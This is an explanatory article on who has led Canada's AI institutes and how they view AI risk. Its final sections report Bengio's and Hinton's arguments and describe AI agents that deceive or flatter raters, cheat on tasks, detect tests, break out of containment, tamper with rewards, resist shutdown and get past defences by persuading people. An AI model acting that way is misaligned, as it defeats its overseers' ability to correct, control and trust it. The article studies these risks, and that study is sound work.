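# Who has led Mila, Vector and Amii, Canada's three national AI institutes, and what they say about AI risk

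## The three institutes, CIFAR and who has held which post since 2017

Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton are Canada's three national AI institutes. Each is a separate non-profit that brings together university researchers, students and partner companies to work on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Since 2017 all three have received federal money through the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, whose research funding passes through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR).

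The institutes owe much of their fame to three scientists. Yoshua Bengio founded Mila, Geoffrey Hinton became chief scientific advisor to Vector, and Richard Sutton took the same role at Amii. Bengio and Hinton warn that AI could cause harm on the scale of human extinction, while Sutton argues that people should accept AI systems taking over the leading role in the world. The institutes' chief executives talk mostly about getting Canadian firms and public services to adopt AI and use it responsibly. None of the three scientists now runs an institute, so readers have to check who held which post at the time to know whether a warning came from an institute's leadership.

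### What the federal money paid for

The federal government put $125 million (all sums are in Canadian dollars unless marked) into the first phase of the strategy, which ran from 2017 to 2022. The money went to CIFAR, which was responsible for designing the phase and carrying it out (CIFAR, 2022). CIFAR already had a long history in AI. According to its 2024–2025 impact report, Hinton belonged to CIFAR's first AI programme in 1987, and from 2004 to 2014 he led the programme that supported early work on deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind today's AI.

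The strategy's main tool for keeping scientists in the country is the Canada CIFAR AI Chair, an award that gives long-term federal funding through CIFAR to researchers who work at a Canadian university and belong to one of the three institutes. According to the Vector Institute's *Annual report 2025-26*, an award lasts five years, and CIFAR can renew it. Vector had 57 faculty members that year, of whom 41 held chairs. Despite its name, the award gives holders, who include Bengio and Sutton, no say in how an institute runs.

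The first phase also supported the institutes, along with national training programmes and studies of AI's effects on society. CIFAR credits the strategy with establishing three new institutes, but Mila began as Bengio's laboratory at the Université de Montréal, which dates from 1993. In 2017 it became a partnership between that university and McGill, working closely with two Montreal schools, Polytechnique and HEC.

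Budget 2021 added $443.8 million for a second phase, over the years to 2031, and the emphasis moved towards business. The *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from the federal industry ministry (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, or ISED), breaks down the sum. CIFAR was to get $208 million over ten years for talent and research. The institutes were to get $60 million over five years, up to $20 million each, to turn research into commercial applications and help firms adopt AI. Another $40 million was for computing and $8.6 million for technical standards. Most of the rest went to the Global Innovation Clusters, industry-led groups that fund joint projects. The 2024 Fall Economic Statement, a mid-year budget update, added $174 million to the strategy, including $24 million over three years for the institutes.

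In the second phase, the ministry paid CIFAR for science and paid the institutes directly for commercial uptake. That is probably part of the reason an institute's chief executive differs in tone from its best-known professors, since the executive has to report to Ottawa on how many firms and workers the institute has helped.

### AI for All

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the next phase, called AI for All, on 4 June 2026. *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) lists its six pillars: protecting Canadians and their democracy, teaching people to use AI, spreading its use through the economy, building computing and talent under Canadian control, growing Canadian AI companies, and forming alliances abroad. *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (Swensrude, 2026) puts the total spending at $2.3 billion.

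Only a small part of that is for the institutes. In ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* the government promises to raise the number of chairs from 130 to nearly 200 and to spend $130 million on commercialisation programmes across the three institutes. Part of that money will support founders-in-residence, who build start-ups on the institutes' research. The government also expects the institutes to write guides for deploying AI in particular sectors and to help spread basic AI education, building on Amii's programmes, which reach 125,000 students a year. These measures support a national target of having 60 per cent of Canadian businesses using AI tools by 2034. About one in eight has formally built AI into its operations now.

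The same document sets aside $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tracks emerging risks and evaluates AI models. It is separate from the three national institutes, though their researchers take part in its work. By Vector's count for 2025–26, nine people from Vector's community joined the research programme that CIFAR hosts for the safety institute. McLauchlan (2026) reported in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* commitments of more than $200 million to the three institutes and the safety institute together, so Mila, Vector and Amii will receive less than her total.

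Sources differ on the number of chairs. The government's strategy starts from 130 but elsewhere says the programme has funded more than 150 researchers. CIFAR's *Statement on Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026) gives a figure of over 140 appointments. The larger figures probably include people who have since left, and 130 is probably the number serving when the government wrote the strategy. The sources agree on a target of nearly 200, and CIFAR has begun to fill the new places, naming six more chairs under AI for All, according to McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*.

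CIFAR and the institutes had reportedly sought $434 million. The $130 million does not show how much of that they received, because it covers only commercialisation and excludes the cost of about 70 additional chairs.

### Who decides what

ISED leads and oversees the strategy. According to ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), CIFAR administers the talent and research part by appointing the chairs, running national programmes and supporting academic training at the institutes. The institutes have their own funding agreements with the ministry for their commercial work. The ministry's evaluators described CIFAR as a coordinator for research and talent that does not manage the wider system. Some interviewees thought the coordination was too loose and risked letting several federally funded bodies duplicate each other's work.

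CIFAR can decide which professors receive chairs, but each institute's own board of directors chooses who runs it. Mila's interim directors elected its first permanent board in May 2018. Six of the twelve volunteer members came from Quebec universities and six from business and finance, including the chairman, Pierre Boivin of the investment firm Claridge. Vector's board has eleven members under Ed Clark, who has chaired it since the institute's founding. Vector also has to satisfy other funders, since the province of Ontario and more than thirty companies pay for its work alongside the federal government.

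Each institute's president and CEO (at Amii, the CEO) runs the organisation and answers to the board.

The scientific director leads an institute's research. Mila's scientific director chairs the Scientific Council and sets the strategic direction of research (Mila, 2025). Vector has called its equivalent the research director. Graham Taylor, who held that post, described it in *Graham Taylor named Vector Research Director* (Vector Institute, 2022) as representing Vector's researchers on the senior leadership team. People in these jobs usually remain working professors, as Taylor did at the University of Guelph.

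Vector described the duties more fully when it advertised the job around the end of 2025, this time under Mila's title. According to its *Scientific Director* notice, the successful candidate would report to the president and CEO, recruit researchers, lead the yearly review of faculty members and act as the main spokesperson for Vector's research. At Mila, the board itself appointed the interim scientific director in 2025, and the board and the Scientific Council together picked the committee that chose the permanent one.

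A scientific advisor is a senior researcher who advises the institute but has no executive authority. Hinton and Sutton have held this role, and Bengio has held it since March 2025. An advisor's opinion about human extinction is therefore personal unless the institute adopts it. A serving scientific director who speaks as a scientist may also be giving a personal opinion, but this is harder to tell because representing the institute's research is part of the job.

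### The office-holders

| Body | Post | Holder | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | President and CEO | Alan Bernstein | 2012 to 2022 |
| CIFAR | President and CEO | Stephen Toope | from 1 November 2022 |
| Mila | President and CEO | Valérie Pisano | from 21 May 2018 |
| Mila | Scientific director | Yoshua Bengio | formally from May 2018, to 28 March 2025 |
| Mila | Interim scientific director | Laurent Charlin | 28 March to 2 September 2025 |
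| Mila | Scientific director | Hugo Larochelle | from 2 September 2025 |
| Mila | Founder and scientific advisor | Yoshua Bengio | from 28 March 2025 |
| Vector | Chair of the board | Ed Clark | from 2017 |
| Vector | President and CEO | Garth Gibson | 2 January 2018 to 3 January 2023 |
| Vector | President and CEO | Tony Gaffney | mid-January 2023 to 6 March 2025 |
| Vector | President and CEO | Glenda Crisp | from 21 April 2025 |
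| Vector | Research director | Richard Zemel | first holder, until 2021 |
| Vector | Research director | Graham Taylor | interim from August 2021, confirmed September 2022 |
| Vector | Research director | Daniel Roy | co-director from 2023, later director, to about January 2026 |
| Vector | Interim research director | Pascal Poupart | from January 2026 |
| Vector | Chief scientific advisor | Geoffrey Hinton | from 2017; present status unclear |
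| Amii | CEO | John Shillington | until 2019 |
| Amii | CEO | Cam Linke | from November 2019 |
| Amii | Chief scientific advisor | Richard Sutton | start date uncertain |

### CIFAR

Alan Bernstein was president of CIFAR when the strategy began. In the autumn of 2021 he told the board that he would leave when his term ended, after ten years as president. The following May, CIFAR (2022) announced that its search committee had unanimously recommended Stephen Toope, who was then vice-chancellor of the University of Cambridge and had sat on CIFAR's board from 2014 to 2017. Toope started on 1 November 2022, according to *Stephen Toope takes on leadership as CIFAR’s President and CEO* (Do, 2022), and was still president when the government announced AI for All. Under the president, Elissa Strome directs the AI strategy at CIFAR.

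### Mila

Mila got its two leaders within a few weeks of each other. Mila (2018) announced on 3 May that Valérie Pisano would become president and CEO on 21 May. She had been chief talent officer at Cirque du Soleil and, before that, a consultant at McKinsey. Her degree is in applied economics, and her career had been in strategy and personnel.

Mila (2018) announced Bengio's appointment as scientific director on 16 May, in a notice that also introduced the new board. The appointment was in one sense a formality, because the announcement about Pisano thirteen days earlier had already given Bengio the title, and he had led the laboratory for a quarter of a century. But the notice marks the point from which he held the post under a board that could replace him.

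Bengio stepped down as Mila's scientific director on 28 March 2025. Some accounts wrongly date the move to 2024. He explained in the statement from Mila (2025) that new research on AI safety was taking up a great deal of his time, and that he found this hard to combine with the director's administrative duties. Mila added that the change would free him for his work on international AI governance. Neither Bengio nor Mila mentioned a disagreement over the institute's direction. He later became scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit that he founded in 2025 and that Mila incubated.

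Mila created the position of founder and scientific advisor for Bengio, and the role involves more than advising. He stayed on the Scientific Council, kept his chair and continued to supervise dozens of graduate students. Still, he was in charge of Mila's science when he spoke about AI risk between May 2018 and March 2025, and since then he has spoken as a member and advisor.

The board named Laurent Charlin, a professor at HEC Montréal, as interim director on the same day. BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director* gives May as his start date, but Mila's announcement made the appointment effective immediately. A seven-member committee then searched for a permanent director, with instructions to consider Mila's own faculty first and outside candidates only if necessary.

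Hugo Larochelle took over on 2 September 2025. He had been head of Google's AI research laboratory in Montreal and was an adjunct professor at the Université de Montréal. He did his doctorate under Bengio and postdoctoral work under Hinton. He and Pisano were both in post in June 2026, when they received Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, at Mila. McLauchlan's report of the visit calls Larochelle "chief scientific officer", while Mila's statement from the same week, *Canada’s National AI Strategy*, calls him scientific director.

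### Vector

Vector has changed leaders more often. Its first president and CEO, Garth Gibson, was a Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist known for his work on large-scale computing and data storage. The board presented him in October 2017 as comfortable in both science and business, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Vector Institute announces its first president & CEO* (2017), and he started on 2 January 2018. He served one five-year term and chose not to seek another. In the Vector Institute's *CEO Update* (2022), the board set 3 January 2023 as his last day and asked Alan Veerman, the chief operations and finance officer, to stand in if the search for a successor ran late.

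Tony Gaffney arrived in the middle of that month. He had run Aon Hewitt Canada, part of a multinational insurance firm, and before that had been a managing partner at the consultancy Accenture. BetaKit's *Vector Institute taps seasoned executive Tony Gaffney to lead AI hub* reported that he would serve an initial five years. He left the post after a little over two, on 6 March 2025, to become special advisor to the chair, with the task of promoting AI as a remedy for Canada's weak productivity. In the Vector Institute's *CEO Update* (2025) he argued that hesitation over adopting AI was putting the country's early lead at risk. Vector gave no other reason for the change and had no successor ready.

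Glenda Crisp took over the vacant post of chief executive at Vector on 21 April 2025, six days after the Vector Institute (2025) announced her appointment. She had been head of data and analytics at Thomson Reuters. Before that, she spent 17 years in technology posts at TD Bank, where she rose to chief data officer. Of the four people who have been chief executive at Mila or Vector since 2018, only Gibson came from academic research.

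Vector's first research director was Richard Zemel, a machine-learning researcher and one of the institute's founders. Taylor took over on an interim basis in August 2021, and Vector confirmed him thirteen months later. Vector named Daniel Roy research co-director in 2023, and by late 2025 he was speaking for Vector as research director. Pascal Poupart of the University of Waterloo, who works on reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error to earn more reward), became interim director in January 2026. The 2025–26 annual report still lists Roy as research director but also notes Poupart's arrival. It names no permanent successor, and Vector's profile page, *Pascal Poupart*, still listed him as interim in June 2026.

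Hinton's current position is the hardest to establish. He became chief scientific advisor when Vector launched in 2017, and people still introduce him with that title. But Vector's 2025–26 annual report lists the board, the leadership team and every faculty member, and he is not on any of those lists. He may still be an advisor, since an advisor need not belong to any of the three groups, but his absence is reason not to count him among the people who run Vector.

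### Amii

Amii has had the steadiest leadership of the three since 2019. John Shillington was CEO in the strategy's early years. Cam Linke succeeded him in November 2019, but Amii did not announce the appointment until April 2020, so some accounts date his tenure from 2020. He was still CEO in June 2026, when he welcomed AI for All in a statement describing how federal support had helped Amii bring work out of the laboratory.

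Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, has been Amii's chief scientific advisor. He first joined CIFAR in 2015, two years before the strategy, as a fellow in the programme that succeeded the one Hinton had led.

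## Responsible adoption: the chief executives and Hugo Larochelle

The people who run the three institutes broadly agree that Canada will get the benefits of AI only if many more firms, hospitals and public bodies use it, and that good practice, testing and law can keep the harms in check. The harms they usually mention, such as biased decisions, leaked personal data and false information, come from systems already on the market. In each case, an organisation chose to use the system and could withdraw it.

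People who worry about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) fear a different problem, loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can correct or stop them. Someone can favour wide adoption and also have this fear, and at least one of the chief executives probably does. Most of them have said a lot about adoption and very little about losing control, but that doesn't mean they think it impossible.

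### Crisp before the Senate

Glenda Crisp, Vector's chief executive, gave one of the fullest accounts of this view on 25 March 2026 to a Senate committee studying AI's effects on Canada. According to the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), she said Canada had fallen from fourth in the Tortoise Global AI Index in 2019 to eighth in 2024. It still ranked third for research, but tenth for commercial strategy and sixteenth for infrastructure.

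Crisp blamed slow adoption mainly on a lack of trust. By her figures, 69 per cent of regular users trust AI, compared with 5 per cent of non-users. She wanted schools across the country to teach the AI course Amii developed. But the figures don't show whether distrust keeps people from using AI or comes from not using it. People who distrust AI have a reason to avoid it, so teaching them about it may not lead them to use it.

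Senator Katherine Hay brought up Hinton and Bengio, whom the committee had already heard from, and asked how to balance fear of AI with the need to lead. Crisp called the concerns legitimate. She pointed to safety researchers at all three institutes and to Vector's work on privacy tools, then said the bigger risk for Canada was falling behind the rest of the world. It isn't clear that Crisp had extinction in mind, because Hay had spoken of privacy and the pace of change. Hay also asked the witnesses to rate their hope about AI from one to ten, and Crisp answered nine.

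She was more cautious about particular uses. She advised against asking ChatGPT for medical advice, and said that companies must be accountable for what their AI does, whether they built it or bought it. The guardrail she most wanted was a new privacy law, because the federal Privacy Act dates from 1983. The Government of Canada tabled a privacy bill that June.

### Vector's figures and its safety work

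Ed Clark, who chairs Vector's board, talks mostly about speed. At a Vector dinner in February 2024, he warned that failing to adopt AI "is going to leave you behind", according to BetaKit's *Vector Institute leaders chart AI hub’s progress and the challenges that remain*. He wrote in Vector's *Annual Report 2024-2025* that Canada must move faster, and a year later asked whether it would move fast enough to keep its lead.

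In his message in the 2025–26 report, Clark cites $3.9 billion of private investment in Ontario AI companies, up 50 per cent in a year, and 121 new companies. He also writes that responsible adoption is accelerating, and gives as evidence that 75 per cent of Ontario companies are now carrying out their plans for AI. The Vector Institute took that figure from a survey question about whether companies had been able to carry out their vision of selling or using AI, which doesn't measure how responsibly they did it. The survey probably also leans towards firms already interested in AI, given how few Canadian businesses have formally built AI into their operations. Clark doesn't mention that, in the same survey, spending on AI research and development in Ontario, including outside research funding, fell by 23 per cent to $796 million.

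Crisp writes in her message in the report that AI has already contributed $100 billion to the Canadian economy, citing a study that Vector commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte. Her figure is the top of Deloitte's range of $82 billion to $100 billion for AI-related jobs between 2019 and 2024. Deloitte projects another $298 billion by 2035. Crisp says the "defining challenge" is helping small and mid-sized firms catch up with large ones in adopting AI, and doing so ethically and fairly.

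Some Vector members research longer-term safety questions through the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme, but most of the practical examples in the annual report concern current products. Vector's engineers built HumaniBench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for fairness, empathy, inclusion and ethical reasoning, and found biases in nearly all the leading models, especially over age, race and language. Vector also updated a guide for hospitals that covers data security, model performance and bias.

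MedMe Health, one of the start-ups Vector helped, makes AI voice agents that answer calls to pharmacies. The company needed to know whether an agent might accidentally give medical advice, mishandle private information or misunderstand callers with unfamiliar accents. With Vector's support, it built a stress test and fixed problems before the launch. This is the most convincing form of responsible adoption, because the company knew what the product was for, could list the likely failures and could correct them.

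In early 2025 Vector ran a broader evaluation of 11 leading models from around the world, using 16 benchmarks, some developed by its own researchers. It published the benchmarks, code and an interactive leaderboard so outsiders could inspect the results and repeat the tests. GlobeNewswire's *Latest News and Press Releases* describes the tests as performance benchmarks. The annual report gives no scores or ranking and presents the evaluation's openness as the achievement. Results like these can help a bank choose between products, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a developer can control its model, since a model can do very well on a task and still be hard to control.

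### Gibson, Gaffney and the reply to Hinton

Garth Gibson, Vector's first chief executive, left in January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT came out and four months before Hinton's warnings became front-page news. His time in office gives little evidence of his views on catastrophic risk.

His successor, Tony Gaffney, had to address the subject almost immediately. In May 2023 Hinton, then Vector's chief scientific advisor, told the *New York Times* about his fears. The Vector Institute (2023) responded publicly that its mission did not contradict Hinton's cautions, and that ignoring the risks and pausing all AI research were both unhelpful. It argued that learning how to deploy AI responsibly was the best way to guard against misuse.

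That is a sensible reply to a worry about misuse, which is how Vector described Hinton's concern, but it does less to address what he said at the dinner nine months later, when he spoke of systems "smarter than us" and said people should be very scared.

Gaffney's remarks were mostly about the economy, though he did tell a Vector Institute summit on generative AI that "we need to weigh the opportunities against the risks." At the 2024 dinner he asked for a new national strategy that put computing power and national datasets first. When he stepped down the following year, he urged businesses to "move forward decisively", according to the Vector Institute's announcement. He doesn't appear to have said publicly what he thinks about extinction or loss of control.

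Vector took the same position on AI for All. The Vector Institute's *Vector welcomes Canada’s AI Strategy* (2026) praised the strategy's help for medium-sized businesses and its national AI education programme, and promised to make sure that Canada "captures every opportunity". It doesn't mention risk or the new money for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Cam Linke's statement welcoming the strategy on Amii's behalf also focused on bringing research out of the laboratory.

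### Pisano and Mila

Valérie Pisano is the least clear fit for this group. Her biography, Mila's *Valérie Pisano*, describes her focus as "human-centric adoption", and the institute she runs offers a good deal of teaching on it. The website that carries Mila's *Rapport d'impact 2025-2026* advertises responsible-AI training for professionals and leaders, a summer school on responsible AI and human rights, a course on using AI to raise productivity in the public service, and publications from an AI policy fellowship. Mila works with the OECD and the United Nations on AI governance, and Pisano sits on the prime minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence.

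An early example of the approach is COVI, a Covid-19 contact-tracing app developed in Canada, whose white paper Mila lists among Pisano's publications. The team planned to use machine learning to estimate each user's risk of infection. Ethical work formed part of the design, and the white paper set out how the team meant to protect privacy and avoid stigmatising people.

Mila's position on the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act is harder to determine. This federal bill would have placed duties on some AI developers and users before harm occurred, and it failed with the larger Bill C-27 in January 2025, as the law professor Teresa Scassa told MPs in testimony on openparliament.ca. Bengio, then Mila's scientific director, used that title when he appeared before the House of Commons industry committee on the bill. His evidence therefore carried some of the institute's authority, but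 it doesn't establish that Mila's board or Pisano took a position.

Pisano has closer links to work on catastrophic risk than the other chief executives. She is on the board of LawZero, Bengio's AI safety non-profit, according to her Mila biography. LawZero's page *Valerie Pisano* lists her among the organisation's people but gives only her Mila title. In March 2023 she also signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, which asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter raised the prospect of losing control of civilisation. Her signature suggests she took that prospect seriously, although she doesn't seem to have set out her own view at any length.

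She has also made the economic case for AI. On 27 May 2026 she appeared in Montreal with Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of the Canadian AI company Cohere, on a panel about turning research into commercial success. The organiser's summary, Cercle canadien's *AI as a Growth Lever* (2026), describes a discussion of technological independence, foreign partnerships and AI as a "sustainable productivity engine", though that phrase may not be hers.

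### Larochelle

Hugo Larochelle came to Mila from Google with three priorities: keeping the research strong, helping professors and students commercialise it, and supporting new start-ups. He also wants more of what he calls "AI and x", where x is another field such as medicine or ecology. Hemmadi (2025), in *Mila’s Hugo Larochelle says academia can do what industry won’t*, describes how Larochelle worked with a doctoral student and an ecologist on a system that counts and identifies trees from drone footage. The system could help check whether forests planted to absorb carbon really exist, as fraud is a problem in that market.

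Larochelle thinks universities should take on research that companies neglect. Large laboratories are spending heavily on scaling up one kind of model and turning it into products. Academics can look for ways to train models with far less energy, build systems that keep learning over time, or work on health and environmental problems that may not be profitable soon. Universities are also freer to publish. Larochelle told Hemmadi that he left Google partly because it had become more reluctant to share its research as competition grew.

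The harms he discusses are usually ones that AI is already causing. In a keynote to journalists in November 2025, reported by World Press Freedom Canada (2025), he compared AI to an intern whose work needs close supervision and fact-checking. One system had mistaken a satirical article from *The Onion* for real news. He warned that AI summaries in search results could take readers and revenue from the publishers who paid for the reporting. He also described the "liar's dividend", which lets a politician dismiss genuine evidence of wrongdoing as an AI fake.

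Larochelle came closest to discussing catastrophic risk when he told BetaKit that he is "vigilant" about some aspects of AI. He didn't name them in the published interview, and went on to say that the technology was ready for wide use in business. He doesn't appear to have said in public whether he agrees with Bengio about catastrophic risk. Bengio supervised his doctorate and praised his appointment, but that doesn't establish whether they agree.

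### Linke and Amii

Cam Linke's main request is to "be a customer of Canadian startups," as he said in BetaKit's *Amii CEO Cam Linke says Canada’s AI strategy requires customers* (2025), a podcast recorded at Amii's Upper Bound conference. He fears that founders and researchers will leave if startups lack buyers at home. Crisp complained to the Senate about the same difficulty, saying that Canadian firms often won't consider a startup until it has an American customer.

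In Amii's *The Business of AI* (2024), Linke argued that firms that invest early in AI gain productivity, data and customers, and that this advantage compounds until others can hardly catch up. He put the share of companies actively using AI at 14 per cent in the United States and 4 per cent in Canada. But he was optimistic about Canada's chances in Amii's *Canadian AI at a “hinge moment of history”* (2025), predicting that the next ten years would produce ten new Googles and that Canada could create half of them.

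He calls himself a technology optimist, according to the Edmonton magazine Edify. In the 2024 interview he complained that the news about AI was always "either doom and gloom or utopia", and said that AI was "not scary once you actually start to dig in". He was reassuring executives who didn't know where to begin, not dismissing Hinton and Bengio.

Linke seems to have made no direct statement in print on existential risk, though he has heard the argument about extinction. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* (Snyder, 2023) reports that in June 2023 he joined Hinton, Bengio and several company heads at a meeting with Chrystia Freeland, then deputy prime minister. One participant said that Freeland heard both sides of the question, but Snyder doesn't say which side Linke took. The 2025 podcast also touched on Sutton's view of AI as the next step in human evolution, but BetaKit's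 written summary omits Linke's response.

Amii sent Stephanie Enders, its chief delivery officer, to the Senate hearing where Crisp spoke. Enders rated her hope for AI at ten out of ten. She also described responsible practice in more detail than Crisp did. Before taking on a project, Amii considers the good and bad effects it could have at full scale. Its teams then write down what data they used, how the model works and what could go wrong. Enders said AI education aims partly to help people know when AI is the wrong tool.

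### When the developer cannot control the system

Suppose a hospital follows all this advice. It tests an AI system on its own patients' records, checks for bias, protects the data and has a doctor approve every decision. These steps should catch many ordinary errors. Now suppose the company behind the system cannot reliably correct or stop the underlying model. The hospital can disconnect its own copy, but it cannot retrain the model and has no power over copies running elsewhere. If the model can detect tests, the hospital's checks may not reveal the problem.

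Good practice in a hospital or a bank doesn't solve this. Senator Marilou McPhedran came close to raising the problem when she asked Crisp what would happen to the country if the risks turned out to be unmanageable. Crisp replied that her view assumed governance and human oversight. She said there would be "major risks" if people took their hands off the steering wheel, but she didn't believe Canada was moving that way. Her answer addresses people choosing to give up control, but not the possibility that they lose control while trying to keep it.

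In a speech reported in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI*, Bengio argued against building superintelligent agents, which pursue goals by acting on their own, and said developers should build AI that doesn't act in this way. A hospital's purchasing rules alone can't make developers do this. At the 2024 dinner, Gillian Hadfield, a Vector faculty member, said that governments should regulate applied AI and the most powerful new models differently. She suggested a register for the largest models, so that a government could block a model until it knew enough about it.

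The executives' best reply is that responsible adoption was never meant to be sufficient on its own. Crisp and Enders both told senators that the institutes have researchers working on safety, and Enders pointed to their joint work through the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Experience with ordinary systems may also help with dangerous ones. Crisp noted that banks adapted well to AI because regulators had examined their mathematical models for decades. A country full of organisations used to such scrutiny might find it easier to demand it of AI developers.

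Hinton has given them some support. When someone at the dinner asked how he reconciled his fears with Vector's work for Canadian firms, he said that it might be rational to stop AI now, but that nobody would because countries are competing and the technology is valuable. He said the best people could do was "stay a bit ahead of the game" and put serious resources into safety. On that reasoning, a Canadian bank that refused to use AI would lose the benefits without making the most powerful models any safer.

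Some Canadian AI executives outside the institutes go further and reject the scenario. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, told Snyder's publication in 2023 that an AI could cause extinction only if people gave it access to nearly all of society's most sensitive systems, which he found "virtually unthinkable". This argument is awkward for anyone who also wants AI in every bank, hospital and ministry, because wider adoption gives AI systems more of that access. Adoption may still be worthwhile, but it makes the safety of the underlying models more important.

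## Catastrophic risk: the arguments of Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton spent most of their careers trying to make neural networks work, and neither campaigned about the risk of human extinction from AI until 2023. Within a few months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, both had concluded that machines smarter than people might be close and that nobody knew how to control them.

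Bengio describes the change as partly a matter of conscience. Bengio (2026) wrote in an open letter to researchers at AI companies, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, that he had played down colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He had told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and other people would fix it in time. ChatGPT made him realize that the field was much further along than he had assumed, and he found it unbearable to leave his children's and grandchildren's future to chance.

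Hinton's reasons were more technical. He left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely, and told the *New York Times* that he used to think such machines were 30 to 50 years away or more. He had come to suspect that digital computers have a better way of learning than brains do. Thousands of copies of one model can study different material and then pool what they learn by combining the changes to their connections, whereas people have to pass on knowledge slowly, in words. He also noted that language models held far more general knowledge than any person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain.

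Bengio, like Valérie Pisano, signed the March 2023 letter asking for a pause, but Hinton did not. In May both men signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

### Bengio's argument

Bengio set out his case in the essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), after Hinton had commented on a draft. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues developed the case further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Bengio was still Mila's scientific director when he published both, but Mila did not adopt either as its own position.

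Bengio starts from the claim that brains are biological machines. If so, engineers can in principle build a computer that learns as well as a person. That computer would soon surpass people because it could copy itself, share what every copy learned and read faster than any human. He thinks anyone who rejects this must believe either that intelligence has a supernatural ingredient or that thinking depends on biological material.

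A more modest objection is that evolution gave brains learning tricks that machines lack, so human-level AI may be very far off. Bengio agrees that brains have such tricks, but replies that researchers are working to reproduce them and that evolution was limited to about 12 watts per brain. The objection is much weaker now than it was in 2023, when Bengio wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that human-level AI could be anywhere from a few years to decades away. In September 2025 he told the UN Security Council that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, according to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*. The following July he told UN News (2026) that AI was already approaching or surpassing human ability in many domains.

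The next premise is that systems trained to pursue goals may acquire goals nobody intended. This can happen when an instruction is badly specified. In Bengio's example, someone asks an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus to kill much of humanity, because the instructions were unclear about harm and people are the main obstacle. Another cause is misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal slightly different from the intended one but behaves well throughout training and testing, so the difference shows only after release.

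Bengio accepts that engineers may learn to align AI with human wishes, but says they haven't yet, and that a small mismatch grows more dangerous as the system grows more capable. He compares such a system to a company. Society wants the company to provide useful things but instructs it to maximise profit within the law. The more powerful the company, the better it gets at finding loopholes, and it may even lobby to change the law.

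Bengio returned to this premise in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), after a series of incidents that year in which AI agents broke out of their containment, cheated on tasks and launched cyberattacks. He traced such behaviour to training. Models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for completing tasks and for pleasing human raters, whom a model can flatter or deceive. He added that words like "seek" were shorthand for behaviour and implied nothing about consciousness. The incidents are good evidence that present training produces agents that break instructions, but weaker evidence that agents carry lasting goals from one task to another, since an agent can cheat on a test with no goal beyond passing it.

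The next concern is that an AI agent may resist correction. An agent can't achieve its goal if someone switches it off, so staying in operation is useful for nearly any goal, as are resources and influence. Bengio and his co-authors add reward tampering, in which an AI seizes control of the mechanism that rewards it. It would then have a strong reason to stop people from taking that mechanism back.

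Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has long argued that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so machines needn't have it. Bengio agrees that nobody should build a survival instinct into an AI. But his argument doesn't depend on one, because an AI can learn self-preservation by imitating human writing or develop it as a means to another goal. Experiments are needed to show how strongly this tendency appears in practice, and the theory describes an ideal goal-seeker better than any existing system.

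Bengio's last premise is that competition weakens caution. Giving AI more autonomy may help companies gain market share and armies gain an advantage. Developers copy what works, so the more autonomous systems spread. People inside the companies often answer that if they stop, a less careful rival or China will build such systems first. In his 2026 letter, Bengio rejected this argument because no company and neither country is prepared to build them safely.

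Someone could accept all four premises and still doubt the catastrophe, because governments and companies would have powerful AI of their own that might defeat a rogue AI. At a meeting at UN headquarters in September 2026, reported in *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), Bengio said that serious risk requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that leaves room to act. Defences address the third condition. He thought that if capabilities kept growing and alignment stayed unsolved, some AI would almost certainly be "smart enough to go through our defenses", perhaps by persuading a person to help. The outcome probably depends on whether the defenders can trust their own AI, which may have the same fault as the attacker if nobody has solved alignment.

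Because their argument doesn't yield a probability, Bengio and his co-authors rely on the precautionary principle, which calls for restraint when a harm would be extreme and its likelihood is unknown. They also cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10 per cent. A rogue AI could arise by accident, or a person who wanted mass death could build one on purpose.

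### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, backed by some 30 countries. That job requires him to represent the views of colleagues who don't share his alarm. Some contributors think loss of control is implausible, some think it is likely, and others think it is improbable but serious enough to prepare for.

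The second edition came out in February 2026. Before its launch, Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), which lists early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of being tested. At a panel that month, he pointed to the rapid rise of autonomous agents and acknowledged deep uncertainty about the risks, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

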